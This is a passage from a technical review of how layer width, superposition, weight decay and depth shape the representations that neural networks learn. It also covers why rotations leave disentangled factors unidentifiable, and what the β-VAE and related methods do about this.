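Even a better decoder cannot always recover the features. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, a ReLU decoder recovers it perfectly. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, which is also the code for an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

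The formulas describe codes that someone could build, but training might produce worse ones. To see which codes training produces, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active in each input. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none. The features were statistically identical, so nothing in the data favoured the ones that got clear directions. Above a critical width, the network represented all the features.

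If E is the average number of active features out of n, this critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), the same form as the requirement for a sparse search. Below the critical width, widening the layer reduces the error only a little, because most of the error comes from missing features. Above it, the error comes from interference and falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

Even the narrowest of these layers represented more features than they had dimensions. But the number of features per dimension was highest near the critical width. Narrowing a layer beyond that point reduces this number, because the network represents fewer of the features.

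### Buying clearer units with width

If crowding causes the mixing, adding units should reduce it. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this with 512 features, each active 1/64 of the time, so about eight were active in each input. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover all 512. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the experimenters could choose its width. Widening the layer added units without giving the network more information about the features.

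A unit counted as monosemantic if, when the features were presented one at a time, a single feature produced more than 99.9% of the unit's summed response. Wider layers had more such units. The loss also fell with width until there were about as many units as features. Beyond that point, extra units mostly made the layer easier to interpret.

However, width alone did not determine whether units were monosemantic. In networks with 1,024 units, changing only the learning rate (the size of the steps in training) could produce either a layer of mostly mixed units or one in which 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, with the same loss. Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic units had negative constants, which kept them from responding to weak signals that were probably interference. When they started all the constants near −1, training reliably produced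 the monosemantic solution at every learning rate they tried.

This worked to some extent in narrower layers too. The more readable networks had slightly higher losses than the mixed ones with 256 to 512 units, but slightly lower losses with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that mixing lets a network compensate for having too few units.

Even the most readable networks still had a few mixed units. The network with 1,024 units had 65, one more than its number of inputs. Together they computed a nearly linear function that slightly raised every feature's output to correct for uncertainty about which features were present. Jermyn and colleagues could therefore explain these units as a group, though none of them represented a feature.

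Clearer units require more computing time. In this network, each added hidden unit connects to 64 inputs and 512 outputs, so it adds 576 weights to train and multiply. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that a narrower, fully connected layer did better with the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse in language models, which must represent a huge number of very rare features.

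The benefit also depends on the features being rare. As the average number of features active in each example approached 64, the number of values the network takes as input, mixed units largely replaced monosemantic ones. At about twice that number, almost no monosemantic units were left. All of these layers had 1,024 units, so the relevant bottleneck was the 64-number input.

### From toy models to language models

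A language model's width limits how many directions it has for its features, and there is some evidence that this affects its performance. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore used the toy model to explain why larger language models have lower losses, adjusting the weight decay to vary the amount of superposition. If the features point in roughly random directions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halves this source of error.

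They compared this prediction with four families of openly available language models, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and looking for overlap in the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. According to Shi and colleagues, the loss fell in proportion to width to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The overlaps in that layer fit the theory, but other mechanisms elsewhere in the network could also make the loss fall with width. In the toy model, the power also changes when some features are far more common than others.

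If the number of parameters is fixed, making a network's layers wider also means having fewer of them. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 152 combinations of depth and width and 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. With their training method, the best number of layers grew roughly as the parameter count to the power of 0.46, which leaves only part of each increase in parameters for width. A wider layer may have less interference, but a network also needs enough layers to use the features it represents.

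### Other causes of mixed units

A unit can respond to several features even when the layer has room for all of them. A rotation alone can make every unit respond to two features whose directions are still at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover them.

Units can also become mixed by accident, even when a network has at least as many units as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks, in which random starting weights sometimes attach several features to the same unit, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. Some of the networks with 1,024 units and equal losses also had mostly mixed units, although they had twice as many units as features.

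A more basic objection is that the toy features are sparse because the experimenters made them so. Elhage and colleagues argue that sparsity is realistic, since most parts of most images do not contain a dog's head and most words do not refer to any particular person. They also point to InceptionV1, an image classifier whose later layers have a larger share of mixed units than its earlier ones. The later layers respond to more complex and presumably rarer things, so superposition would explain the pattern. But nobody knows all the features in a real network or how often they occur together, so researchers cannot check the assumption directly. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

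### What this implies for narrow layers

The toy models suggest that how often factors are active together matters more than how many there are. Every pendulum in the SciNet experiment had both a spring constant and a damping factor, so both factors were always active. Two such features cannot share a unit the way French and dogs can, because they would interfere on every input. A layer with at least two units has room for both, so superposition gives no reason to expect mixing, though a rotation could still cause it. If the layer had only one unit, the dense toy models suggest that it would represent the more important factor or, if the two were correlated, some combination of them.

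Language is at the other extreme, with a vast number of features, each absent from almost every text. A narrow layer in a language model should therefore represent many features in overlapping directions, and its units should be harder to interpret than a wider layer's. An even narrower layer should lose some features altogether. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the networks were more likely to keep the common ones, so a very narrow layer would lose mainly rare features.

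Speech is somewhere in between, because it has few phones but a sound is normally only one of them at a time. A property that matters only for vowels and one that matters only for plosives are therefore rarely needed together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, where sharing causes the least interference. That could be why the two-unit speech network used the same axis for tongue position and voicing, although Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

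## The view that wide networks find low-dimensional structure unforced

Some researchers hold, contrary to Kramer, that ordinary training often produces low-rank weights even without a narrow layer to impose them. They think width is the wrong thing to measure, because a layer with hundreds of units can have activations that vary in only a few directions. The number of these directions is the layer's effective dimension. If the three water-tank readings were the activations of a three-unit layer, its effective dimension would be one.

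### Why small weights favour low rank

The argument starts with weight decay, which Hinton used in the family-tree network. Shrinking every weight a little at each step has much the same effect as adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose two weights, a and b, act one after the other, and their product has to be 9. The penalty is smallest when a = b = 3, which gives 9 + 9 = 18. With L weights in a row, the penalty is again smallest when they are all equal, which gives L × 9^(2/L).

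The same holds for matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. If a linear network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, and their product has singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, the smallest possible penalty is:

L × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

As L grows, every term with a non-zero singular value approaches 1, so the sum in brackets approaches the rank. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (2025) also shows that penalising the factors amounts to penalising an approximation of the product's rank, and that the approximation gets closer with more factors.

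A product with one singular value of 2 has the same total stretch as a product with two singular values of 1.

| Matrices in the product | Penalty at rank 1 | Penalty at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 20 |

A penalty on a single matrix favours spreading the stretch over both directions. With two matrices, how the stretch is spread makes no difference to the penalty. With three or more, the penalty favours rank 1, where all the stretch is in one direction.

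Depth can have this effect even without a penalty. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed deep linear classifiers trained without weight decay. Early in training, the larger singular values of the product of the weight matrices grow proportionally faster than the smaller ones, so a small initial lead widens. Low-rank weights also produce larger outputs for the same total weight size, which lowers the training loss. They proved that, for very deep networks and under some symmetry conditions, the best solution places the classes evenly around a circle. This takes only two dimensions and is the same arrangement that a two-unit layer would force on a shallow network.

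However, Garrod and colleagues showed that width works against the low-rank tendency, because random starting weights in a very wide network give all the useful directions a nearly equal start. They trained image classifiers ending in a stack of ReLU layers and found that adding layers to the stack lowered the effective dimension of the class outputs, while widening the layers generally raised it. Across 45 classifiers of handwritten digits, those with lower-dimensional outputs tended to do worse on test images.

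### Jacot's bottleneck rank

The formula for matrices does not cover networks with ReLUs, because the usual definition of rank only applies to linear functions. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, therefore used a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest k for which the function can be computed in two steps, the first reducing the input to k numbers and the second calculating the output from them. A ReLU network must be able to compute both steps, which rules out tricks such as packing two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. Reproducing the points of a circle has a bottleneck rank of two, even though a single angle locates each point, because of the wrap-around problem that SciNet had with qubits.

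In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, Jacot (2023) calculated how large the weights of a deep network must be to represent f. For a network with L layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is approximately:

L × R₀(f) + R₁(f)

R₀ is a kind of rank. Jacot proved that it equals the bottleneck rank for a large set of functions and conjectured that it always does. R₁ measures irregularity and is large if f stretches its inputs strongly. Since L multiplies only R₀, a deeper network puts more weight on low rank relative to regularity.

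The second term matters because a function of rank one can fit any training set by placing the examples along a line and mapping each point on the line to the right output. But if the outputs depend on two factors, the line has to wind back and forth through a two-dimensional region, and R₁ grows at least as fast as log N, where N is the number of examples. The total size of the weights is then roughly L + log N for the rank-one solution and 2L plus a constant for the correct one, where L is the depth. So the correct solution has smaller weights as long as the depth is small compared with log N. For deeper networks, the solution with the smallest weights has too low a rank.

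In Jacot's experiments, networks often fitted the data with too high a rank, but never with too low a rank. Jacot considers too high a rank less harmful than too low a rank, since a function of higher rank can approximate the correct one as closely as needed. On a task of rank two, networks with more than 25 layers failed to train, and their weights shrank to zero.

Jacot also found that if f has rank k, almost every weight matrix in such a network has k singular values close to 1, and the others shrink in proportion to 1/√L or faster. The activations in almost every hidden layer are then approximately k-dimensional, however many units the layer has. The exceptions are typically near the input and the output.

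This result assumes that the layers are fully connected and use ReLU or a similar activation function, and that training ends with a sum of squared weights close to the smallest possible. The layers must also be wide enough: N(N + 1) units per layer are sufficient for N examples, though far fewer are often enough.

The result for activations also needs a large learning rate. Jacot gives an example in which the weights are small but activations still grow without limit as layers are added. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle on a solution where tiny changes to the weights cause big changes in the loss. Jacot showed that a learning rate proportional to 1/L, which is large for a network with L layers, excludes solutions with exploding activations.

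Jacot trained a network with 25 layers of 200 units to predict how an optimisation would progress from a given starting point. Each starting point was a long list of numbers, but the outcome depended almost entirely on two quantities: its position along a fixed axis and its distance from that axis. After training, each weight matrix in the middle of the network had two large singular values. Starting points that differed only by a rotation around the axis had almost the same activations as early as the second hidden layer.

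*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) extends part of the theory to residual networks, in which each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. It finds that when the network is infinitely deep and the penalty is very weak, the cost of a function lies between two measures of its rank.

### A wide code that uses few dimensions

Autoencoders allow a direct comparison between narrow layers and wide layers of low effective dimension. In *Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder*, Jing, Zbontar and LeCun (2020) inserted several linear layers, each as wide as the code, between the encoder and the decoder. These layers do not let the network compute anything new, because a product of matrices is another matrix, and Jing and colleagues folded them into the encoder after training. But during training they make the weights a product of many factors, which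 favours low rank.

The first test used pictures of squares and circles that varied in seven ways: three for colour, two for position, and one each for size and shape. The code had 32 units. An autoencoder with two extra linear layers used close to seven dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder and autoencoders with a penalty on the size of the code used many more, although all of them reconstructed the pictures well.

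Jing and colleagues then trained autoencoders on photographs of faces and generated new faces by decoding random codes. They scored these faces by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so a lower score is better.

| Units in the code | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 78.2 | 60.1 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 53.9 |
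| With four extra linear layers | 81.6 | 64.6 | 47.6 | 42.7 | 42.0 |

Narrowing the ordinary autoencoder's code from 512 to 256 units helped, but adding linear layers to the 512-unit code helped more. With codes of 128 units or fewer, the extra layers made the results slightly worse, presumably because those codes had no spare dimensions.

The low-rank codes also helped in recognising handwritten digits when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled images, a classifier using these codes had an error rate of 10.2%, compared with 30.2% for one using an ordinary autoencoder's codes and 25.1% for a network trained on the labelled images alone. With all 60,000 labels, the error rate was 1.9% with either autoencoder's codes and 0.8% for the network trained on labels alone. Both autoencoders had 128 code units, so this experiment does not show whether a narrow code would have done as well.

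The benefit came from training the extra layers. It weakened when Jing and colleagues fixed the layers' weights at random values, and it disappeared when they put activation functions between the layers.

The experimenter still had to choose the number of linear layers, though not the width of the code. On the digits, two extra layers left 70 dimensions in use, four left 39, eight left 8 and twelve left 4. The generated digits were best with 39 dimensions and worst with 4. Doubling the variance of the starting weights in the eight-layer version raised the number in use from 8 to 43. So, as with Miller and colleagues' noisy channels, the number of dimensions in use depends on how strongly the experimenter restricts the code.

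### Measuring the dimension of trained networks

Researchers use two main measures of a layer's effective dimension, which can give very different answers. The effective rank depends on how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, the effective rank is:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

It is 4 if four directions have equal shares, and about 1.4 if one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%.

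Intrinsic dimension instead counts how many numbers are needed to locate a point among its neighbours. On a line, the number of neighbours within a given distance doubles when the distance doubles, and on a surface it quadruples, so one can estimate the dimension from the distances between points. A curve that winds through a hundred directions has an intrinsic dimension of one but may have a high effective rank.

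In image networks, the intrinsic dimension is usually far below the width. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated it at 16 for a face-recognition network and 19 for an image classifier, each with 512 units in the layer studied. They then trained another network to compress the classifier's 512 numbers to 19. Accuracy on a set of 100 image categories dropped from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers kept most, but not all, of the useful information.

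The 2026 review *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* describes work by Ansuini and colleagues, who found that the intrinsic dimension of image networks rises and then falls from layer to layer. It also reports that networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer classified test images more accurately. Another study it covers tracked this dimension during training. The dimension fell steadily when the labels were correct, but when some were wrong, it fell at first and then rose as the network began to fit the errors.

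Language models have a similar profile. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured five models with 4,096 units per layer and found intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), intrinsic dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. If width determined the dimension, the wider models should have had higher peaks.

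But good language models do not simply compress their input from layer to layer. In the models Cheng and colleagues studied, the dimension of the representations rose to a peak in the early or middle layers and then fell. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (2026) reports the same peak in a newer set of models.

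The expansion seems to reflect something the models learn about language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the text, the dimension stayed low in every layer, and in the one model they followed through training, the peak grew as training went on. The layers at the peak were roughly the first whose activations worked well for other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Models whose peak began in an earlier layer predicted text better, though with only five models this is weak evidence.

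Near the output, the relationship between dimension and performance is reversed. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that better-performing Llama models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer. Whether a low dimension accompanies better performance can therefore depend on the layer.

A low intrinsic dimension also does not mean a narrow layer would be enough. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, kept only the 50 directions with the most variance in the last layer of a language model with seven billion parameters. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 97.0% to 30.8%. When they removed only those 50 directions, accuracy was unchanged. The layer's activations may lie on a surface of low dimension, but the surface curves through many more directions,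 and accuracy depends on the ones with little variance.

Li and colleagues also found that the effective rank collapses at the very start of training, grows two- to threefold while the model learns short word sequences, and then falls again while the model gets better at using longer contexts.

The weights of language models support the theory less. A model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, multiply pairs of weight matrices, so weight decay should lower the rank of the products. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that it did, and that the lower rank could harm language models.

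Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on more modern models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. At the usual strength of weight decay, the products had nearly the highest rank their shape allows. Making weight decay ten times stronger roughly halved the rank of one type of product and barely changed the other. Models trained with stronger weight decay than usual also learned new tasks better afterwards. Han and colleagues suggest the lower rank may be one reason, but the stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made topics and sentiment easier to read from the activations.

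*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a penalty designed to concentrate the singular values of weight matrices. In a language model with 257 million parameters, the penalty more than halved the matrices' average effective rank and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. Much of the rank therefore seems unnecessary, but standard training does not remove it. The low intrinsic dimension of language models' activations must come at least partly from something other than low-rank weights.

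### When very wide networks stop learning features

In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, a very wide network fits its training data while its hidden activations barely change. In a simple network with H hidden units, the output is often the sum of the units' contributions divided by √H. To change the output by 1, each unit then needs to change by only about 1/√H, which is about a thousandth in a network with a million units. As the width goes to infinity, the change in each unit goes to zero, so the features stay as the random starting weights set them, and training only changes how the network combines them.

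*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the result with word codes for American cities and states. In the lazy regime, the codes were essentially random. With a different scaling of the weights and learning rates, an infinitely wide network learned codes that separated cities from states. In the simple network above, dividing by H instead of √H has this effect, because each unit must then change by about 1. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), this scaling lets the features adapt to the data. A very wide network can therefore still learn features, although a common scaling can prevent it from doing so.

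Some researchers think the lack of feature learning matters less than this suggests. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) argues that an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature the network could need, so the last layer only has to reweight them. In this account, infinitely wide models do worse in practice because theorists usually assume plain gradient descent, while the best finite networks are trained with more advanced methods.

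A narrow layer can also restore feature learning. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Acceleration and Feature Learning in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks*, placed a layer of fixed width inside an otherwise infinitely wide network. Because only finitely many units in that layer share the change in the output, their activations move noticeably and come to depend on the data. On handwritten digits and small photographs, these networks trained much faster than infinitely wide ones without a narrow layer, and typically performed better. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer after the bottleneck.

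Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, studied the same kind of network before training, when its weights are random. An extremely deep and wide ReLU network loses the ability to distinguish between inputs, but adding a narrow layer can preserve some of that ability if the variance of the weights is in the right range. The narrow layer also makes the network's outputs depend on one another, because they are all computed from the same few numbers.

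These are the clearest cases in which a wide network benefits from a narrow layer. But they show only that the narrow layer's features respond to the data, and neither study tested whether a person could interpret them.

### Few dimensions spread over many units

The same gap exists in wide networks that find low-dimensional structure. The middle layers of Jacot's network had 200 units but only about two dimensions, so the activations of most units had to be combinations of the same two numbers. Jacot notes that these dimensions match position along the axis and distance from it only up to a bijection, meaning any one-to-one relabelling, so the two numbers could equally be the sum and difference of those quantities.

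Low-rank autoencoders need an extra step to identify the few dimensions they use. *Reduced Representations of Rayleigh-Bénard Flows via Autoencoders* (2024) applies the method of Jing and colleagues to simulated fluids heated from below. It finds the code's directions with a singular value decomposition after training, which here amounts to PCA on the code. The decomposition shows how many dimensions the code uses, but a high-variance direction can still mix several factors.

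## The view that narrowness cannot settle what each unit means

A network may find exactly the right number of dimensions and still leave open what each unit stands for. Suppose an autoencoder with two code units learns to reproduce pictures of a pale disc on a black background. The discs differ only in their size, s, and their brightness, b. In the ideal case, the first unit holds s and the second holds b. Now replace them with their scaled sum and difference:

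u = (s + b)/√2

v = (s − b)/√2

The decoder can undo the change by first calculating s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, then continuing as before. A disc with s = 3 and b = 1 now has the code (2.83, 1.41) instead of (3, 1), but the decoder recovers the original values and draws the same picture.

The old and new networks give the same output for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set, so their losses are equal on any data. But each new unit responds to both factors. Making a disc larger by 1 raises both u and v by 0.71, and making it brighter by 1 raises u by 0.71 and lowers v by 0.71. A penalty on the size of the code is also the same for both networks, because the squares of the two activations add up to 10 in each. The change only turns the axes of the code by 45 degrees and flips one of them.

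Statisticians call hidden quantities identifiable if the data determine them, apart from harmless choices such as their order and units of measurement. Here the loss does not make size and brightness identifiable, because a network with two units can mix them freely. Narrowing the layer to one unit would not help, because the network would then lose one of the two factors.

Linear autoencoders have the same freedom, even with the penalty on large weights that Kunin and colleagues studied, because that penalty still permits rotations. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, describe an ideal code for faces, with one unit each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first unit holds 0.75 times the angle plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. The code still reconstructs faces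 as well as before, but none of its units has a simple meaning.

A nonlinear encoder has even more freedom, because it can apply any continuous one-to-one function to the code, as long as the decoder can reverse it. Requiring the units to vary independently, as SciNet's penalty did, does not always rule out the alternatives. For example, if size and brightness are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, their scaled sum and difference are independent too.

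Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this also happens with distributions other than the normal. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions produce new variables that each depend on every factor but have exactly the same joint distribution as the original factors. One can build such a function by stretching each factor until it follows a standard normal distribution, rotating the result and then reversing the stretching.

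Two different sets of factors can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method trained only on the pictures cannot tell which set is the true one, and a code that separates the factors in one set mixes those in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even unlimited data would not help. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), predicts a similar result for factors that are not independent.

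The theorem covers arbitrary data and methods with no built-in bias towards particular codes. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have some structure that a suitable method could use. To use it, the method needs a bias towards some codes over others that are equally accurate, and that bias has to match how the data were generated.

### How the β-VAE comes to separate factors

The β-VAE, which SciNet borrowed from, does have such a preference. For each input, its encoder gives every code unit a mean μ and a spread σ. The decoder receives μ + σε, where ε is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. The loss for one input is:

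reconstruction error + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The first term measures how well the decoder reproduces the input from the noisy code. The second is a penalty summed over the units. Its μ² part penalises the encoder for spreading the codes far apart, and the rest penalises it for reducing the noise. As in Miller and colleagues' noisy channels, a unit that carries only noise incurs no penalty. When the noise is small, halving σ gives one more binary digit of precision and adds about 0.69 to the penalty. An ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger value, which penalises information more heavily.

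*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the average penalty is an upper limit on the information that passes through the code. When the penalty is weighted heavily, the codes of different inputs overlap, and the decoder sometimes confuses them. These mistakes matter least when inputs with neighbouring codes look alike, so the network learns to give similar-looking inputs neighbouring codes. Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blurred spot that varied in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four units, and in places a small change in the code made the spot jump. The β-VAE used two units, and the spot moved smoothly as the code changed.

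Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness alone does not stop the axes from rotating. They suggest that factors separate because some help reconstruction more than others. In a second experiment, they gave a decoder the true factors of simple white shapes through noisy channels and gradually raised the total information the channels could carry. At first the network transmitted only position, then also size, and later shape and orientation. This supports the idea that factors differ in this way. But each factor already had its own channel, so the experiment could not show that a network would separate them by itself.

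Rolínek and colleagues worked out why the difference in value matters. In a standard VAE, the noise in one unit is independent of the noise in the others. Suppose a decoder turns a code (x, y) into three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise in the two units has variances p and q, the average squared error that it causes is:

(4² + 3² + 5²)p + (1² + 1² + 1²)q = 50p + 3q

The penalty mainly limits the product pq. If that product is 1, the error is smallest, at 24.5, when the network makes x much more precise than y. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the formula becomes 30.5p + 22.5q. Both units now matter about equally, so making one more precise than the other helps little, and the smallest possible error is 52.4. The rotation therefore more than doubles this part of the VAE's loss, although it had no effect on an ordinary autoencoder's loss.

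With the best rotation, small changes in different units change the output in perpendicular directions. In the example, turning the original code by about 5 degrees achieves this and lowers the error from 24.5 to 23.2. PCA also uses perpendicular directions. In a nonlinear network the match with PCA is local, so the directions can change from one part of the code to another. Rolínek and colleagues presume that people chose independent noise for computational convenience, which is why their title says "by accident".

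They tested the explanation by letting the noise in different units be correlated. The noise can then rotate with the code, so no rotation has an advantage. On the same white shapes, they scored each network from 0 to 1 by comparing the most informative unit for each factor with the second most informative. The β-VAE scored 0.33, the version with correlated noise 0.12 and a plain autoencoder 0.09. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the independent noise with a more flexible kind and changed nothing else. On pictures of coloured objects in a room, a similar score fell from 0.53 to 0.18. In both experiments, the networks became worse at separating factors without becoming wider.

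The explanation also implies that if two factors change the picture equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, the noise does not locally favour them over any rotated pair of the same factors. For example, moving a round spot sideways changes the picture as much as moving it up, so horizontal and vertical axes have no local advantage over diagonal ones.

### Scoring a code against known factors

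Researchers call a code disentangled if each unit follows one factor and ignores the others. To measure this, they use data whose true factors they know. There are many such metrics, and Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, distinguish three properties that the metrics measure:

- Modularity is high when each unit carries information about only one factor.
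- Compactness is high when only one unit carries information about each factor.
- Explicitness is high when a simple model, such as a weighted sum of the units, can predict each factor.

Their modularity score is based on how much each unit reveals about each factor separately. For each unit, it divides the largest of these amounts by their sum. It then averages the results over all units and rescales the average so that 0 means every unit reveals the same amount about every factor and 1 means each unit reveals something about only one. The original disc code scores 1, while the rotated code scores 0 if size and brightness have the same distribution. Both codes have perfect explicitness, because the rotated code still gives the size as u + v and the brightness as u − v, apart from a constant scale. Two codes with the same content can therefore have the best and worst possible modularity.

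### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks to test how reliably the β-VAE and its relatives separate factors. They compared six methods on seven sets of simple pictures, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They scored the networks on six metrics. Every network had ten code units and the same layers, so differences in width could not explain differences in the scores.

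The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently the best. On average, method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. A run with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed could score higher than one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

The lucky runs are also hard to recognise. The metrics need the true factors, which are missing in any real attempt at discovery, and neither the reconstruction error nor the other label-free measures reliably picked out the good networks. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on data with known factors and reusing them elsewhere. The chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% on different data, and 54.9% with both different data and a different metric, which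 is little better than chance.

Most of these methods aim for independence, but they achieved even that only partly. As the penalty grew, the noisy codes that the decoder received became less correlated. But with most methods the noise-free means, which people usually inspect, became more correlated.

All of the methods in the study produced some networks with good scores, so the study does not show that they are useless. But with the width fixed at ten, the same method on the same data could produce either a separated or a mixed code, and the experimenter could not tell which from the training.

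### Information that fixes the axes

One reply to the theorem is to give the network an auxiliary variable along with the pictures, such as the time of each observation or a label, as Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) do in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. Suppose the discs come from two factories, and each picture is labelled with its factory. In the first, size and brightness vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and their scaled sum and difference are uncorrelated. In the second, size has a variance of 4 and brightness still has a variance of 1. The sum and difference now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so a network that requires its units to be independent within each factory can rule out the sum and difference as units.

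Hyvärinen and colleagues train a network to distinguish real pairs of an observation and its auxiliary variable from pairs in which they have shuffled the variable. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applies the same idea to VAEs. But the auxiliary variable may not fully separate the factors. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes conditions under which the variable determines the factors only up to a linear transformation, which would still allow the rotated disc code.

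Paired examples also help. If two discs differ in size but not in brightness, the original code changes in one unit and the rotated code changes in both. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), the network learns from pairs that share some factors, without labels showing which factors or how many. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) considers pairs that share known factors, and pairs labelled to show which example has more of a factor.

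Other methods assume that the data are sparse in some way. If only a few factors change from one moment to the next, a code that mixes factors tends to change more units than one that gives each factor its own unit. If each factor affects only some of the pixels, a unit that mixes factors tends to affect more pixels than a unit that represents one. Training can therefore favour the code in which fewer units change or each unit affects fewer pixels.

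Restricting the decoder can have a similar effect. An additive decoder draws a separate picture from each block of units and adds the pictures together, so it cannot easily represent one object with units from two blocks. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues write in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) that this identifies the blocks but not the units within them. It also requires data that are sums of such pictures. In their test on pictures in which two balls could overlap, the correlation between the code and the balls' true coordinates was 0.38 with an additive decoder and 0.71 with their own method.

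The method in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) looks for sudden jumps in how common different values are. Suppose discs below a certain size are rare at every brightness. On a plot of size against brightness, the density of discs then jumps across a straight line parallel to the brightness axis. A smooth one-to-one function can bend this line but cannot remove the jump. If every factor has such jumps, training can search for a code in which all the lines are straight and parallel to its axes. The paper guarantees only that such a code recovers which interval between jumps each factor lies in, up to the order of the factors and the direction of each scale, and not the exact value within that interval.

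### A theorem without labels

Simon and colleagues have the strongest recent guarantee for learning from unlabelled data alone. They suppose that the data are x = f(z), where z lists the factors and f is a one-to-one function with a power series around every point, including (after a suitable rescaling of the factors) the edges of their range. Their theorem for factors that may depend on each other has three further conditions:

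- At every point, changing different factors moves x in perpendicular directions, so ∂f/∂zᵢ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.
- If two such functions describe the same data, consider the rotation that relates their two sets of directions. Wherever its derivatives of every order with respect to each single factor are all zero, its mixed derivatives must be zero too.
- The factors have a bounded range, and every combination of their values can occur. More exactly, after a separate continuous stretching of each factor, the possible values of z fill a hypercube, the equivalent of a square in any number of dimensions.

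If two models meet these conditions and produce the same distribution of x, they have the same factors, though possibly in a different order and with each factor's values separately relabelled one-to-one.

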